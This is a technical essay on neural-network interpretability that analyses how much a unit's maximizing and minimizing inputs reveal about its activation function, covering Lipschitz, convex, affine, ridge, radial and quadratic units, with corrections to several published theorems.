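If a single-input unit has an activation range of 1, with its extremes at inputs 0.2 and 0.8, its activation changes by 1 over a distance of 0.6. Its Lipschitz constant $L$ must therefore be at least $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$.

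| $L$ | Possible values at 0.5 | Radius | Smallest guaranteed error | Share of inputs the user can place on the right side of $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 0.5 only | 0.30 | 0.17 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 90% |
| 2.5 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 80% |
| 3.33 | 0 to 1 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 60% |
| 10 | 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 20% |

At the smallest possible $L$, only a straight line can join the two extremes, so the remaining uncertainty is to the left of 0.2 and to the right of 0.8. When $L$ is 3.33, the unit can stay at 0 until 0.5 and still reach 1 at 0.8, as $f_1$ does. At this value and above, the worst-case error is no better than that of guessing the midpoint. In general, this happens when $L$ is at least $2R/D$, where $D$ is the distance between the extremes. The first half of Theorem 4 in Geirhos and colleagues proves this, and their Theorem 5 adds that the easiest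 grade of prediction fails under the same condition.

The paper's summary table says that a user can tell which extreme $f(x)$ is closer to "only for small $L$". This overstates what the user can tell if the claim must hold for every input. At $L = 2$, the activation at 0.5 could be 0.4 or 0.6, so either extreme could be closer, and some input is ambiguous in this way for every $L$ above the minimum of 1.67. If a few mistakes are tolerable, the table's claim is too restrictive, since the user can still place 60 per cent of inputs correctly at $L = 3.33$.

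### A correction to Theorem 4

The second half of Theorem 4 covers constants below $2R/D$. Let $a$ be the distance from the left end of the interval to the nearer extreme, and $b$ the same distance on the right. Geirhos and colleagues state that some function with the same extremes forces an error of at least $L\max\{a, b\}$. This can't be right as stated, because with extremes at 0 and 0.6, a range of 1 and $L = 2.5$, the bound is $2.5 \times 0.4 = 1$, but Proposition 1 guarantees an error of at most 0.5 for the same unit.

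The proof compares two functions that agree between the extremes. Beyond them, one function stays flat and the other turns back with slope $L$, so they end up $L\max\{a,b\}$ apart. By Lemma 3, the unavoidable error is half that distance. The second function must also stop falling when it reaches $f_{\min}$. With $L = 3$ in the same example, it would otherwise fall to $-0.2$ at the right-hand end, which is below $f_{\min}$.

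The envelopes give the exact answer for a single input:

$$\text{smallest guaranteed error} = \tfrac{1}{2}\min\{R,\; \max(LD - R,\; La,\; Lb)\}.$$

The term $LD - R$ comes from the region between the extremes, which the published bound leaves out. With extremes at 0 and 1, a range of 1 and $L = 1.5$, the published bound is 0, but the activation at 0.5 could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75. Even with the corrected bound, the error is 0 only for a constant unit, or when the extremes lie at the two ends of the interval and $L$ is so small that the unit's response must be a straight line.

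### Images instead of a line

A Lipschitz bound is more informative on a line, where every point between the extremes is fairly close to at least one of them, than in image space, where an image can be far from both. Suppose the photographs of the van, the terrier and the blank wall are all a distance $D$ from one another. The unit's Lipschitz constant $L$ must be at least $R/D$, which already allows the activation to change by the full range $R$ over a distance of $D$. The van's activation could therefore be anything from $f_{\min}$ to $f_{\max}$.

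The user learns only about two balls, one around each extreme. Geirhos and colleagues measure distance in this class by the sup norm, the largest difference in any single pixel value. In that norm, a ball of radius 0.15 is a cube with sides of 0.3. It covers up to 30 per cent of the inputs in one dimension, but at most $0.3^d$ of them with $d$ pixel values. Taking more measurements doesn't solve this, because the number of balls needed to cover the box grows exponentially with $d$. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) gives a lower bound showing that this exponential dependence on dimension is intrinsic to explaining Lipschitz functions.

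### Lipschitz constants of real networks

The balls around the extremes may contain nothing of interest, depending on $L$. A radius is guaranteed only if $L$ is at least as large as the unit's true constant. If the user's estimate is too low, the radius will be too large, and some inputs inside the ball may have low activations.

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even with two layers, as *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) points out. No known method does it efficiently in general, so researchers bound the constant from above or below. The usual upper bound is the product of the layers' constants. If one layer stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 4, together they stretch them by at most 12. This bound always holds, but it can be far above the true constant because the inputs one layer stretches most may not be the ones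 the next layer stretches most. For fifty layers with a constant of 4 each, the bound is about $10^{30}$.

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant $L$ of ResNet50, a convolutional classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs. Their lower bound was the largest stretching factor at any of 200,000 images, calculated from the matrix of derivatives at each image. The product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude higher. Even before training, it was around $10^{27}$. With $L = 10^{27}$, the guaranteed radius for a class score with a range of 10 is $5 \times 10^{-27}$. Two different digital images with 8-bit colour differ by at least $1/255$ in some pixel value, so the ball of that radius around the maximizer contains no other image.

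Khromov and Singh give no product bound for vision transformers, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant when their inputs are unrestricted. On a bounded set of images a finite constant normally exists, but multiplying the layer constants doesn't give it.

Khromov and Singh think that the lower bound is much closer to the true value. They trained a small network on points in a square 10 units wide, where they could sample densely enough to check. The lower bound from the 45 training points was 135.8, sampling a million points raised it to 144.2, and the product bound was 389.1. For ResNet18, a shallower relative of ResNet50, they looked for steeper places by mixing the images with the largest derivatives, but this shifted the distribution of derivative sizes upwards by less than a factor of 2.

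This is good evidence about the network's behaviour near its data, which was the study's aim. For a feature visualization, the relevant slope is around the optimized image, which usually lies far from any photograph. On a small network, inputs from outside the training distribution raised the lower bound only marginally, but an optimized image is a more extreme case because the search can move wherever the activation rises. These results make a moderate $L$ plausible but don't guarantee it.

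Estimates from pairs of images look even more encouraging. *Beyond Lipschitz* (2026) reports constants between 0.0077 and 0.0106 for AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, depending on how many images the algorithm processed at a time. If the larger figure applied to a unit with a range of 1, the radius would be $1/(2 \times 0.0106) \approx 47$. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, opposite corners of the box of 224 × 224 colour images are $\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$ apart in Euclidean distance, so on that scale a ball of this radius could contain many photographs.

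But a ratio over pairs of data points is again a lower bound on $L$, so the radius is at most 47. Pairs also tend to miss steep regions between two images. For one small network, Khromov and Singh got 8.84 from pairs of training points and 19.39 from derivatives at the same points. Averages describe ordinary sensitivity well but are even less suitable here, because a single steep region near the maximizer would hardly change them. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* gives a mean stretch of 0.081 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, for a network trained to keep stretching low. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) averages the local constant over 100 ImageNet images.

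Tighter upper bounds exist for small networks. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares several on three-layer networks with 100 to 400 neurons per layer, trained on handwritten digits. Bounding the slope only near the maximizer is more promising, since the radius formula requires $L$ to hold only inside the ball around that point. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) computes certified bounds of this kind, also for digits, to find how far an input can move without changing the network's classification. The distances it certifies are on average 6.14 times those from a trivial bound. Computing the exact local constant is NP-complete, according to *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), so it remains infeasible for large networks.

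Developers can also train a network to have a small Lipschitz constant, and *LipNeXt* (2026) does so at ImageNet scale. The softmax function, which converts class scores into probabilities, has a constant of $1/2$. Luo and colleagues prove this value, which is smaller than the 1 given in earlier work, and *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) extends the result to all the usual $p$-norms. If a network's class scores, taken together, have a constant of 1, then each class probability has a constant of at most $1/2$, and a probability that ranges from 0 to 1 has a guaranteed radius of 1.

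A radius of 1 is small in a space 388 across. A change of that size, spread evenly over the image, moves every pixel value by about 0.0026, less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Two photographs that differ by 0.2 in a typical pixel value are about 78 apart. Even this unusually smooth unit could have any activation on a photograph that far from both extremes.

The choice of units can also mislead. Many networks receive images that software has normalized by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by the channel's standard deviation. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) shows that the Lipschitz constant for raw pixels is at most the constant for normalized inputs divided by the smallest standard deviation. If that deviation is 0.25, a user who forgets the conversion may overstate the guaranteed radius fourfold.

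Changing the norm has a larger effect. A unit with a Euclidean constant of $L$ can have a sup-norm constant of up to $388L$, because many tiny changes can add up. Adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to change a classifier's answer, exploit this. If changing each pixel value by at most $8/255$ can move a class probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the sup-norm constant must be at least 25.5, and the radius for a range of 1 can be at most $5/255$. A ball of that radius contains slightly altered copies of the maximizer but no other photograph.

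### Convex functions

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph is never below the graph. A ReLU neuron in a network's first layer is a convex function of the input. Units in later layers generally aren't, because a negative weight makes a convex contribution concave.

Geirhos and colleagues regard convexity as a particularly strong assumption, since the activation can't rise above the straight line from the minimum to the maximum. For a unit with a minimum of 0 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 1 at $x = 1$, they compare the line $f(x) = x$ with a function that stays at 0 until 0.5 and then climbs. The two differ by 0.5 at the bend, so any single estimate there is off by at least 0.25 for one of them. Theorem 3 generalizes this to an unavoidable error of a quarter of the range. They take this to mean that convexity might lower the error from a half to a quarter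 of the range, but no further.

In fact it doesn't lower the worst-case error at all. Nothing requires the bend to be at 0.5. Compare $f(x) = x$ with

$$g(x) = \max\{0,\; 100(x - 0.99)\},$$

which stays at 0 until 0.99 and then shoots up to 1. Both are convex, and a single ReLU neuron can compute either of them. At 0.99 they differ by 0.99, so every decoder has an error of at least 0.495 on one of them. Moving the bend to 0.9999 raises this to 0.49995, and the error approaches half the range as the bend approaches 1.

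As with $f_1$ and $f_2$, adding a slight slope removes the ties, and here the function stays convex. The piecewise linear function through $(0, 0)$, $(0.99, 0.01)$ and $(1, 1)$ has 0 as its only minimizer and 1 as its only maximizer, but it still differs from $f(x) = x$ by 0.98 at $x = 0.99$.

Convexity does help with other measures of success. The user knows that $f(x) \le x$, so the activation at any input below 0.5 must be closer to the minimum than to the maximum. Above 0.5, it could be closer to either. For example, at 0.75 the line equals 0.75 and $g$ equals 0. Predicting $x/2$ everywhere gives an average error of at most 0.25, compared with the 0.5 that is unavoidable for unrestricted functions. A quarter of the range is therefore the right figure for average error in this example, but Theorem 3 is about the largest error.

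A convex function on a box always has a maximizer at a corner, where every pixel value is 0 or 1. The visualization of a convex unit can therefore consist entirely of fully saturated colours, even if the unit responds only weakly to some of them.

### Affine functions on a box

An affine function is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i.$$

Every first-layer neuron computes a linear function of its input before applying its nonlinearity, so the linearity assumption holds for these real units, and the user can check it. The extremes of such a simple function might seem enough to determine it.

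On the box $[0,1]^d$ they don't. Each term $w_i x_i$ is largest at $x_i = 1$ if the weight is positive and at $x_i = 0$ if it is negative. The maximizer therefore shows the sign of every weight and nothing about its size. If no weight is zero, the minimizer is the photographic negative of the maximizer and adds no information. The two values add a little, because

$$f_{\max} - f_{\min} = \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i|.$$

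The range gives the total size of the weights, and $f_{\min}$ fixes the constant $b$ once the weights are known. These are two equations in $d + 1$ unknowns, which leaves 150,527 degrees of freedom for a $224 \times 224$ colour image.

Two pixel values are enough to see the effect:

| Input | $(0,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | $(0,1)$ | $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |

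Both functions have their only minimum at $(0,0)$ and their only maximum at $(1,1)$, and they take the same values at those points. At $(1,0)$ they differ by 0.8, so any decoder is off by at least 0.4 for one of them. Their values at $(1,0)$ also fall on opposite sides of the midpoint, so even the easiest grade of prediction is impossible. With weights of 0.99 and 0.01, the unavoidable error rises to 0.49.

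This example contradicts a step in the proof of Theorem 6. Geirhos and colleagues write that if the minimizer is $(0,0)$, the constant must equal $f_{\min}$, and so the user can recover $f$ exactly. The constant is known in that case, but the maximum then gives only the sum $w_1 + w_2$, and any two positive weights with that sum are possible. The proof's general formulas for the weights can't determine them, because their denominator is zero in this case.

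The theorem still holds, because its stated error is positive only when the extremes are $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, which happens when the weights have opposite signs. The proof for that case uses one function that depends only on $x_1$ and another that depends only on $x_2$. The same idea works when the signs agree, because the functions $x_1$ and $x_2$ can both have $(0,0)$ as minimizer and $(1,1)$ as maximizer, and they differ by the whole range at $(1,0)$. The negative result is therefore stronger than the published one, with an unavoidable error of half the range whenever the two extremes differ in at least two pixel values. Theorem 7, the version for the easiest grade, extends in the same way.

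For images, the ambiguity can be large. Suppose one unit computes the average brightness of a photograph and another reads only a single pixel value in the top left corner. A white image is a maximizer of both, with activation 1, and a black image is a minimizer of both, with activation 0. Yet setting that one value to 0 in the white image leaves the first unit's activation above 0.99 and reduces the second's to 0. If the corner-reading unit also gives every other pixel value a tiny positive weight, the white and black images become its unique extremes, and the user still can't tell the two units apart.

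The difficulty comes from the shape of the box as much as from the function, and it doesn't arise under the fixed-length constraint that Erhan and colleagues used.

### The cases that can be recovered

Geirhos and colleagues prove that the extremes always determine the function for only two classes on the list, both in Theorem 8. One is the class of constant functions. If $f_{\min} = f_{\max}$, the activation is the same everywhere, so the user can tell that the unit is constant from these two values alone, without the images or any prior assumption about the unit.

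The other is the class of affine functions of one variable. Two points determine a straight line, so a non-constant function must be

$$f(x) = f_{\min} + \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}\,(x - x_{\min}).$$

If $f$ is linear, with a minimum of 0.2 at $x = 0$ and a maximum of 0.7 at $x = 1$, then $f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x$, and the activation at 0.3 is 0.35. The positions of the extremes show only whether the line slopes up or down, since a sloping line on an interval always has its extremes at the ends.

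An affine function of many pixel values can also be recoverable if its minimizer and maximizer differ in only one of them. Suppose a pixel value is 1 in both images. Lowering it can't reduce the activation at the minimizer, so its weight isn't positive. Lowering it also can't increase the activation at the maximizer, so its weight isn't negative and must be zero. The same argument works for a value that is 0 in both images, leaving a function of a single variable.

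## Functions that their maximizer does reveal

On the box $[0,1]^d$, the maximizer of an affine unit reveals the sign of every weight but nothing about its size. If the user instead searches the ball of inputs of length at most $r$, the extremes of the same unit reveal every weight exactly.

### Affine units on a ball

Write the unit as $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $w \cdot x$ is at most $\|w\|\,\|x\|$, and it reaches that value only when $x$ points in the direction of $w$. So, for any non-constant unit,

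$$x_{\max} = r\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}, \qquad x_{\min} = -x_{\max}, \qquad f_{\max} = b + r\|w\|, \qquad f_{\min} = b - r\|w\|.$$

The average of the two values is $b$, and half their difference is $r\|w\|$. Substituting these into the formula for $f$ gives

$$f(x) = \frac{f_{\max} + f_{\min}}{2} + \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2r^2}\;(x_{\max} \cdot x).$$

The extremes supply everything on the right-hand side of this formula, so a decoder that uses it makes no error at any input. The units $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ share both extremes on the unit square, but on the disc of radius 1 their maximizers are about $(0.99, 0.11)$ and $(0.11, 0.99)$, which are 77 degrees apart.

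The box limits each pixel value separately, while the ball limits the length of the whole input, so the best input on the ball has pixel values proportional to the weights. More generally, if the limit applies to the $p$-norm of the input, with $p > 1$, the size of each entry of the maximizer is proportional to $|w_i|^{1/(p-1)}$. At $p = 4$, weights in the ratio 9 to 1 appear in the picture as about 2.1 to 1, so a viewer who reads the weights directly from the picture underestimates the difference. As $p$ grows, the ball approaches a box and the ratio approaches 1. At $p = 1$, only the pixel with the largest weight has a nonzero value.

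The formula assumes a ball centred on the all-zero image. For a ball around another image $x_0$, such as uniform grey, the user measures $x$ and $x_{\max}$ from $x_0$. A ball of radius 0.5 around mid-grey fits inside the box of valid images. An affine function's values on a small ball determine it everywhere, so the user can search this ball and still predict activations for photographs outside it. But a photograph whose 150,528 values typically differ from grey by 0.2 is about 78 away from grey, or 155 times the radius, so an error in the measured range can grow by that factor in the prediction.

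Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge in a remark that their negative results for affine functions depend on bounded inputs. They write that on unbounded inputs the maximizer would be proportional to the weight vector, and that regularization could allow reliable prediction even on bounded inputs. Strictly, no maximizer exists on unbounded inputs, but gradient ascent moves in the direction of the weight vector.

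Their suggestion about regularization works exactly for one simple penalty. Suppose the user maximizes $f(x) - \lambda\|x - x_0\|^2$, where $x_0$ is mid-grey. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$x^* = x_0 + \frac{w}{2\lambda}.$$

This image lies inside the box as long as no weight exceeds $\lambda$ in size. A user who knows $\lambda$ can then compute $w$ from the image and $b$ from its activation, without a minimizer. If $\lambda$ is too small, the pixels with the largest weights saturate and no longer show the sizes of those weights. Other penalties distort the image differently. At an optimum inside the box, $w = \lambda \nabla R(x^*)$, so the user must know the regularizer $R$ to recover the weights from the image.

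### Ridge functions

A ridge function has the form $f(x) = g(w \cdot x)$, where $w$ has length 1 and the profile $g$ takes a single number. A first-layer neuron computes such a function, and its bias and nonlinearity form the profile. If $g$ is increasing, the maximizer on a ball of radius $r$ centred at zero is $rw$, whatever the exact shape of $g$. Researchers can therefore read first-layer filters directly, because the neuron's output depends only on the input's overlap with the weights. This doesn't hold for a first-layer channel average taken after the nonlinearity, because the average sums many ridge functions with their weights at different positions.

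The extremes give only the two ends of the profile, $g(-r)$ and $g(r)$, so the smallest guaranteed error is still half the range, as with any monotone function. The user does learn the order of the activations, which none of the three levels of prediction measures. An input with a larger $w \cdot x$ has a higher activation, so the user can rank any collection of photographs correctly without knowing $g$, and would always pick the right photograph in Borowski's two-photograph task.

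To recover the profile $g$ in one scan, the user feeds in $tw$ for values of $t$ from $-r$ to $r$ and records each activation. The user can then look up $g(w \cdot x)$ for any new input $x$. With finitely many readings, the activation must lie between the two neighbouring ones. If those readings differ by 0.1, their midpoint is off by at most 0.05. For a ReLU neuron, two different readings above the threshold are enough, because the profile there is a straight line.

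All of this requires $g$ to be increasing. Suppose instead that $g$ peaks at $0.3r$ and falls on either side. Every input with $w \cdot x = 0.3r$ is then a maximizer. If the user searches at fixed length $r$, the image has a component of $0.3r$ along $w$ and one of about $0.95r$ in directions to which the unit doesn't respond. Similarly, a neuron tuned along one dimension and insensitive to another has a continuum of optimal stimuli instead of a single peak, according to *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* (DiMattina and Zhang, 2013), a review of methods for choosing stimuli while recording from neurons.

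### Radial functions

A radial unit responds to resemblance to a template $c$:

$$f(x) = g(\|x - c\|),$$

with $g$ decreasing. If $c$ is among the allowed inputs, it is the maximizer, and the image shows the template exactly. The profile is missing again. The unit might respond only to near copies of $c$, or to almost everything except the images furthest from it. A scan along any line from $c$ to the furthest allowed input supplies $g$, and even without the scan the user knows that inputs closer to $c$ have higher activations.

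If $c$ lies outside the allowed set, the search returns the closest allowed input. For example, if $u$ is a unit vector, templates at $2u$ and $3u$ both have the maximizer $u$ on a ball of radius 1 centered at the origin. The image then gives the template's direction but not its distance from the origin.

Searching only among inputs of a fixed length, as Erhan and colleagues did, causes a less obvious problem. If $\|x\| = r$, then

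$$\|x - c\|^2 = r^2 + \|c\|^2 - 2\,c \cdot x,$$

so the distance to the template depends on $x$ only through $c \cdot x$. On the sphere, a radial unit is therefore a ridge unit, and no number of measurements at that length can tell them apart. Changing the contrast can. As the user scales up the image $tc$, an increasing ridge unit in the direction of $c$ keeps rising, while the radial unit peaks at $t = 1$ and then falls.

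### Quadratic units

A quadratic unit adds up products of pairs of pixel values. In matrix form, $f(x) = x^\top H x$ with $H$ symmetric. Let $v_1, \dots, v_d$ be the eigenvectors of $H$, perpendicular to one another and of length 1, with eigenvalues $\mu_1 \ge \dots \ge \mu_d$. If $a_i$ is the component of $x$ along $v_i$, then

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \mu_i a_i^2, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i^2 = r^2$$

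on the sphere of radius $r$. The activation is highest when $x$ puts all its length into $v_1$, so the maximizer is $r v_1$, with an activation of $\mu_1 r^2$. The minimizer is $r v_d$. Since squaring removes the sign, $-r v_1$ is also a maximizer, and the unit responds just as strongly to the image with its contrast reversed.

Suppose $d = 3$, $r = 1$ and the eigenvalues are 1, 0.99 and $-1$, so the activation is 1 at $v_1$, 0.99 at $v_2$ and $-1$ at $v_3$. The extremes give $v_1$ and $v_3$, and in three dimensions $v_2$ must be the direction perpendicular to both, but its eigenvalue could be anything from $-1$ to 1. If a user concludes from the maximizer that the unit detects $v_1$, and so predicts 0 for any perpendicular pattern, the prediction is wrong by 0.99 at $v_2$. In $d$ dimensions, the extremes leave $(d-1)(d-2)/2$ parameters of the function undetermined, or 32,385 for a grey patch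 of 16 × 16 pixels.

A linear term makes the maximizer depend on $r$. Berkes and Wiskott (2006), in *On the Analysis and Interpretation of Inhomogeneous Quadratic Forms as Receptive Fields*, study functions of the form

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2} x^\top H x + q^\top x + b.$$

For small $r$ the linear term dominates and the maximizer points along $q$. For large $r$ the quadratic term dominates and the maximizer approaches the leading eigenvector. For example, the maximizer of the unit $f(x) = x_1 + x_2^2$ points along $x_1$ up to $r = 0.5$, but has turned by 60 degrees at $r = 1$ and by 84 degrees at $r = 5$. Different choices of $r$ can therefore give very different pictures of this unit, all of them correct. Berkes and Wiskott usually set $r$ to the average length of the inputs, so that the optimum is comparable in length to a typical input.

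They find the maximizer without gradient ascent. At the optimum on the sphere,

$$x = (\lambda I - H)^{-1} q,$$

where the unknown number $\lambda$ lies between $\mu_1$ and $\mu_1 + \|q\|/r$. The length of $x$ decreases as $\lambda$ grows, so repeatedly halving the interval leads to the value at which the length is $r$. The method requires $q$ to have some component along the leading eigenvector. In the example above it has none, and for $r > 0.5$ the user must add that component separately.

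### Invariances around the optimum

Berkes and Wiskott's method for recovering directions such as $v_2$ starts at the maximizer. At an ordinary point on the sphere, the activation stays constant along a surface of $d - 2$ dimensions, so finding some change that preserves it is unremarkable. At the maximizer, the activation usually falls in every direction, so the unit has no strict invariance there. Berkes and Wiskott therefore look for the directions in which the activation falls most slowly.

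To keep the length fixed, they move along great circles:

$$x(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\, x_{\max} + \sin(\alpha)\, r w,$$

where $w$ has length 1 and is perpendicular to $x_{\max}$. The second derivative of the activation along this path, per unit of distance travelled, is

$$w^\top H w - \frac{x_{\max}^\top H x_{\max} + q^\top x_{\max}}{r^2}$$

at the optimum. The subtracted term is the same for every $w$, so ranking the directions only requires comparing $w^\top H w$. The method restricts $H$ to the directions perpendicular to $x_{\max}$ and takes the eigenvectors of the restricted matrix, starting with the largest eigenvalue.

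Without a linear term, these are the remaining eigenvectors of $H$, and the second derivative towards $v_i$ is $\mu_i - \mu_1$. With eigenvalues of 1, 0.99 and $-1$, this derivative is $-0.01$ towards $v_2$ and $-2$ towards $v_3$, so the curvature reveals $v_2$, the direction missing from the maximizer. If the user knows that the unit is exactly $\frac{1}{2}x^\top H x$, these measurements determine it. The maximum gives $\mu_1$, the curvatures give the other eigenvalues, and the directions give the eigenvectors.

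Berkes and Wiskott tried this on quadratic units trained on moving 16 × 16 windows over natural images. They used slow feature analysis, which looks for functions whose output changes as slowly as possible over time. One unit's two largest eigenvalues were 6.56 and 6.54, almost as close as in the invented example. Its optimal stimulus was a small striped patch, and its activation fell most slowly in the direction that shifted the stripes. After a 90-degree turn along that great circle, the image was orthogonal to the original, but the activation was still 99.6 per cent of the maximum. In another direction, which rotated the stripes, the activation dropped below 80 per cent after 55 degrees. The project page, *analysis of inhomogeneous quadratic forms as receptive fields*, interprets the first five invariances of a different unit as changes of phase, rotation, position, curvature and size.

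Some direction always has the smallest curvature, so Berkes and Wiskott also tested whether the flattest directions were flatter than expected by chance. They generated 50,000 random quadratic functions whose outputs on the image data had the same mean and variance as those of the trained units. By this comparison, 28 per cent of the invariances of the first 50 units were significant, and 46 of the 50 units had at least three significant invariances. For most of these units, the optimal stimulus alone therefore does not show several directions in which the response is unusually flat. Berkes and Wiskott warn against displaying those directions as separate pictures, because a direction that looks like noise can still produce a clear change, such as bending the stripes, when added to the optimal stimulus.

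### A whole circle of maximizers

When the two leading eigenvalues are exactly equal, the unit has no single best image, even up to sign. Adelson and Bergen's energy model of 1985 is the standard example. It describes complex cells, neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond to stripes of a certain orientation regardless of exactly where the light and dark bands fall. The model squares the outputs of two filters and adds them:

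$$f(x) = (u \cdot x)^2 + (v \cdot x)^2.$$

Both filters are striped patches that fade out towards the edges, with the stripes of $v$ shifted by a quarter of a cycle from those of $u$. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular and of length 1, every input $r(\cos\theta\, u + \sin\theta\, v)$ is a maximizer on the sphere. Changing $\theta$ slides the stripes along.

Gradient ascent stops at one point on the circle, and the starting noise determines which. The resulting picture shows stripes in definite positions, but a viewer can't tell from it whether those positions matter, because the unit $(u \cdot x)^2$ can have the same extremes as the energy unit. Both units reach $r^2$ at $ru$, and both fall to 0 at any pattern perpendicular to $u$ and $v$. At $rv$, where the stripes have moved by a quarter of a cycle, the energy unit is at its maximum and $(u \cdot x)^2$ is 0. By Lemma 3, even a user who knows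 that the unit is quadratic can't guarantee an error below half the range. Repeating the search from different noise would help, because it would find stripes in new positions each time for the energy unit but only $ru$ and $-ru$ for the other.

Even complete knowledge of $f$ does not determine the filters. Berkes and Wiskott show that rotating the filters with positive weights among themselves, or those with negative weights among themselves, leaves every output unchanged. In the energy model, for example, $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(u-v)/\sqrt{2}$ give the same output as $u$ and $v$. When they applied random rotations to the filters of one trained unit, the new filters were less structured than the originals but computed the same function.

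### Curvature in deep networks

Erhan and colleagues later extended the analysis of invariances to deep networks. A deep unit has no single matrix $H$, so the analysis uses the unit's second derivatives at the optimum the search found, which describe the activation only in a small neighbourhood. For a quadratic unit, the curvature at the maximizer determines the activation around the whole great circle, but a deep unit's activation can fall sharply or rise again farther along. Berkes and Wiskott say that their definition of invariance applies only locally and that they follow the path further only for visualization.

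ReLU networks are piecewise affine, which poses another difficulty because their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. If the maximizer lies inside an affine piece, only the term that is the same for every $w$ remains, and the method ranks all directions equally. The user then has to take steps large enough to leave the piece and record the activation along the way.

*Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances* applies the approach to hidden units of a tiled convolutional network, in which neighbouring positions need not share a filter. It reports that the invariant directions give information that the optimal stimulus does not, and that units look more meaningful after unsupervised pretraining than with random weights. *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* instead chooses image transformations in advance and measures how well the features tolerate them. It found that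 in deep autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct their input, deeper layers are invariant to more complex transformations. If this holds more generally, a single maximizer leaves out more about a deep unit than about a shallow one.

### Optimal stimuli on the boundary

For some networks, the architecture alone restricts where the maximizer can be. In 2008, DiMattina and Zhang proved such a result for models of sensory neurons, and DiMattina and Zhang restate it in their review. The conditions are that

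- the network consists of successive layers, and no layer has more neurons than the one before it;
- every neuron's gain function, which converts its summed input into its output, is increasing;
- the weight matrices between layers are non-degenerate, meaning that they have full rank;
- the stimulus is a list of activities of the input units, such as pixel values.

The optimal stimulus then lies on the boundary of any closed set of allowed stimuli. The proof follows from the chain rule. With weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_k$, final weights $w$, and diagonal matrices $D_j$ that hold the slopes of the gain functions, the gradient of the unit is a positive multiple of

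$$W_1^\top D_1\, W_2^\top D_2 \cdots W_k^\top D_k\, w.$$

Read from the right, the calculation starts with a non-zero vector. Multiplying by positive slopes keeps it non-zero, and so does multiplying by $W_j^\top$, because this matrix has full rank and maps a layer back to one at least as large. The gradient is therefore never zero. It would have to be zero at a maximum in the interior of the allowed set, so no maximum can lie there.

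If gain functions can be flat in places, as ReLU is below zero, the unit may have plateaus, but it still can't have a peak from which every small move reduces the activation. The condition on layer sizes is essential. With one input and two hidden neurons,

$$f(x) = 1 - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x)$$

has its peak at 0.5, in the middle of the interval. The condition on the stimulus matters too. A neuron that prefers stripes at 45 degrees has a peak inside the range of angles, since an angle isn't the activity of an input unit.

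DiMattina and Zhang show as a corollary that if the experimenter limits the total power of a stimulus, the best stimulus has the maximum allowed power, so a search can ignore weaker ones. They note that many visual, auditory and touch neurons respond more as contrast increases. The theorem also excludes radial units with a template inside the allowed set.

Knowing that the maximizer lies on the boundary reveals very little about the rest of the function. On a ball, it fixes only the maximizer's length, one number out of 150,528 for a colour photograph. On a box, it reveals even less, because an image is on the boundary if any pixel value equals 0 or 1, as is true of many photographs. The units $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ satisfy every condition, yet they reach the same maximum and minimum at the same points of the square.

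Many units in image classifiers don't satisfy the conditions. The first convolutional layer of Inception-V1 (GoogLeNet) has 802,816 values according to Geirhos and colleagues, more than five times as many as its input. DiMattina and Zhang point out that the conditions apply only to the *functional network*, the part that connects the unit to the input, which can shrink from layer to layer even if the full network grows. A first-layer neuron easily satisfies them, since it takes a small patch as input and produces one number. A unit near the output that depends on the entire first layer doesn't, unless someone finds a smaller network that computes the same function. Its maximizer may still be on the boundary, but the theorem doesn't imply that it is.

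### Checking that a unit belongs to a class

Each class has a property that a user can test with the derivatives that activation maximization already requires, or by inspecting the weights:

| Class | Property to test |
|---|---|
| Affine | The gradient is the same vector at every input |
| Ridge, increasing profile | All gradients are positive or zero multiples of one vector |
| Radial, decreasing profile | Every non-zero gradient points towards the same image |
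| Quadratic | The matrix of second derivatives is the same at every input |
| Convergent network | Layers never grow, weight matrices have full rank and gain functions increase |

Someone without derivatives, such as an experimenter recording from a neuron, can use activations alone. An affine unit's activation halfway between two inputs is the average of its activations at the two. For a quadratic unit, any four equally spaced inputs on a line satisfy

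$$f(x+3h) - 3f(x+2h) + 3f(x+h) - f(x) = 0.$$

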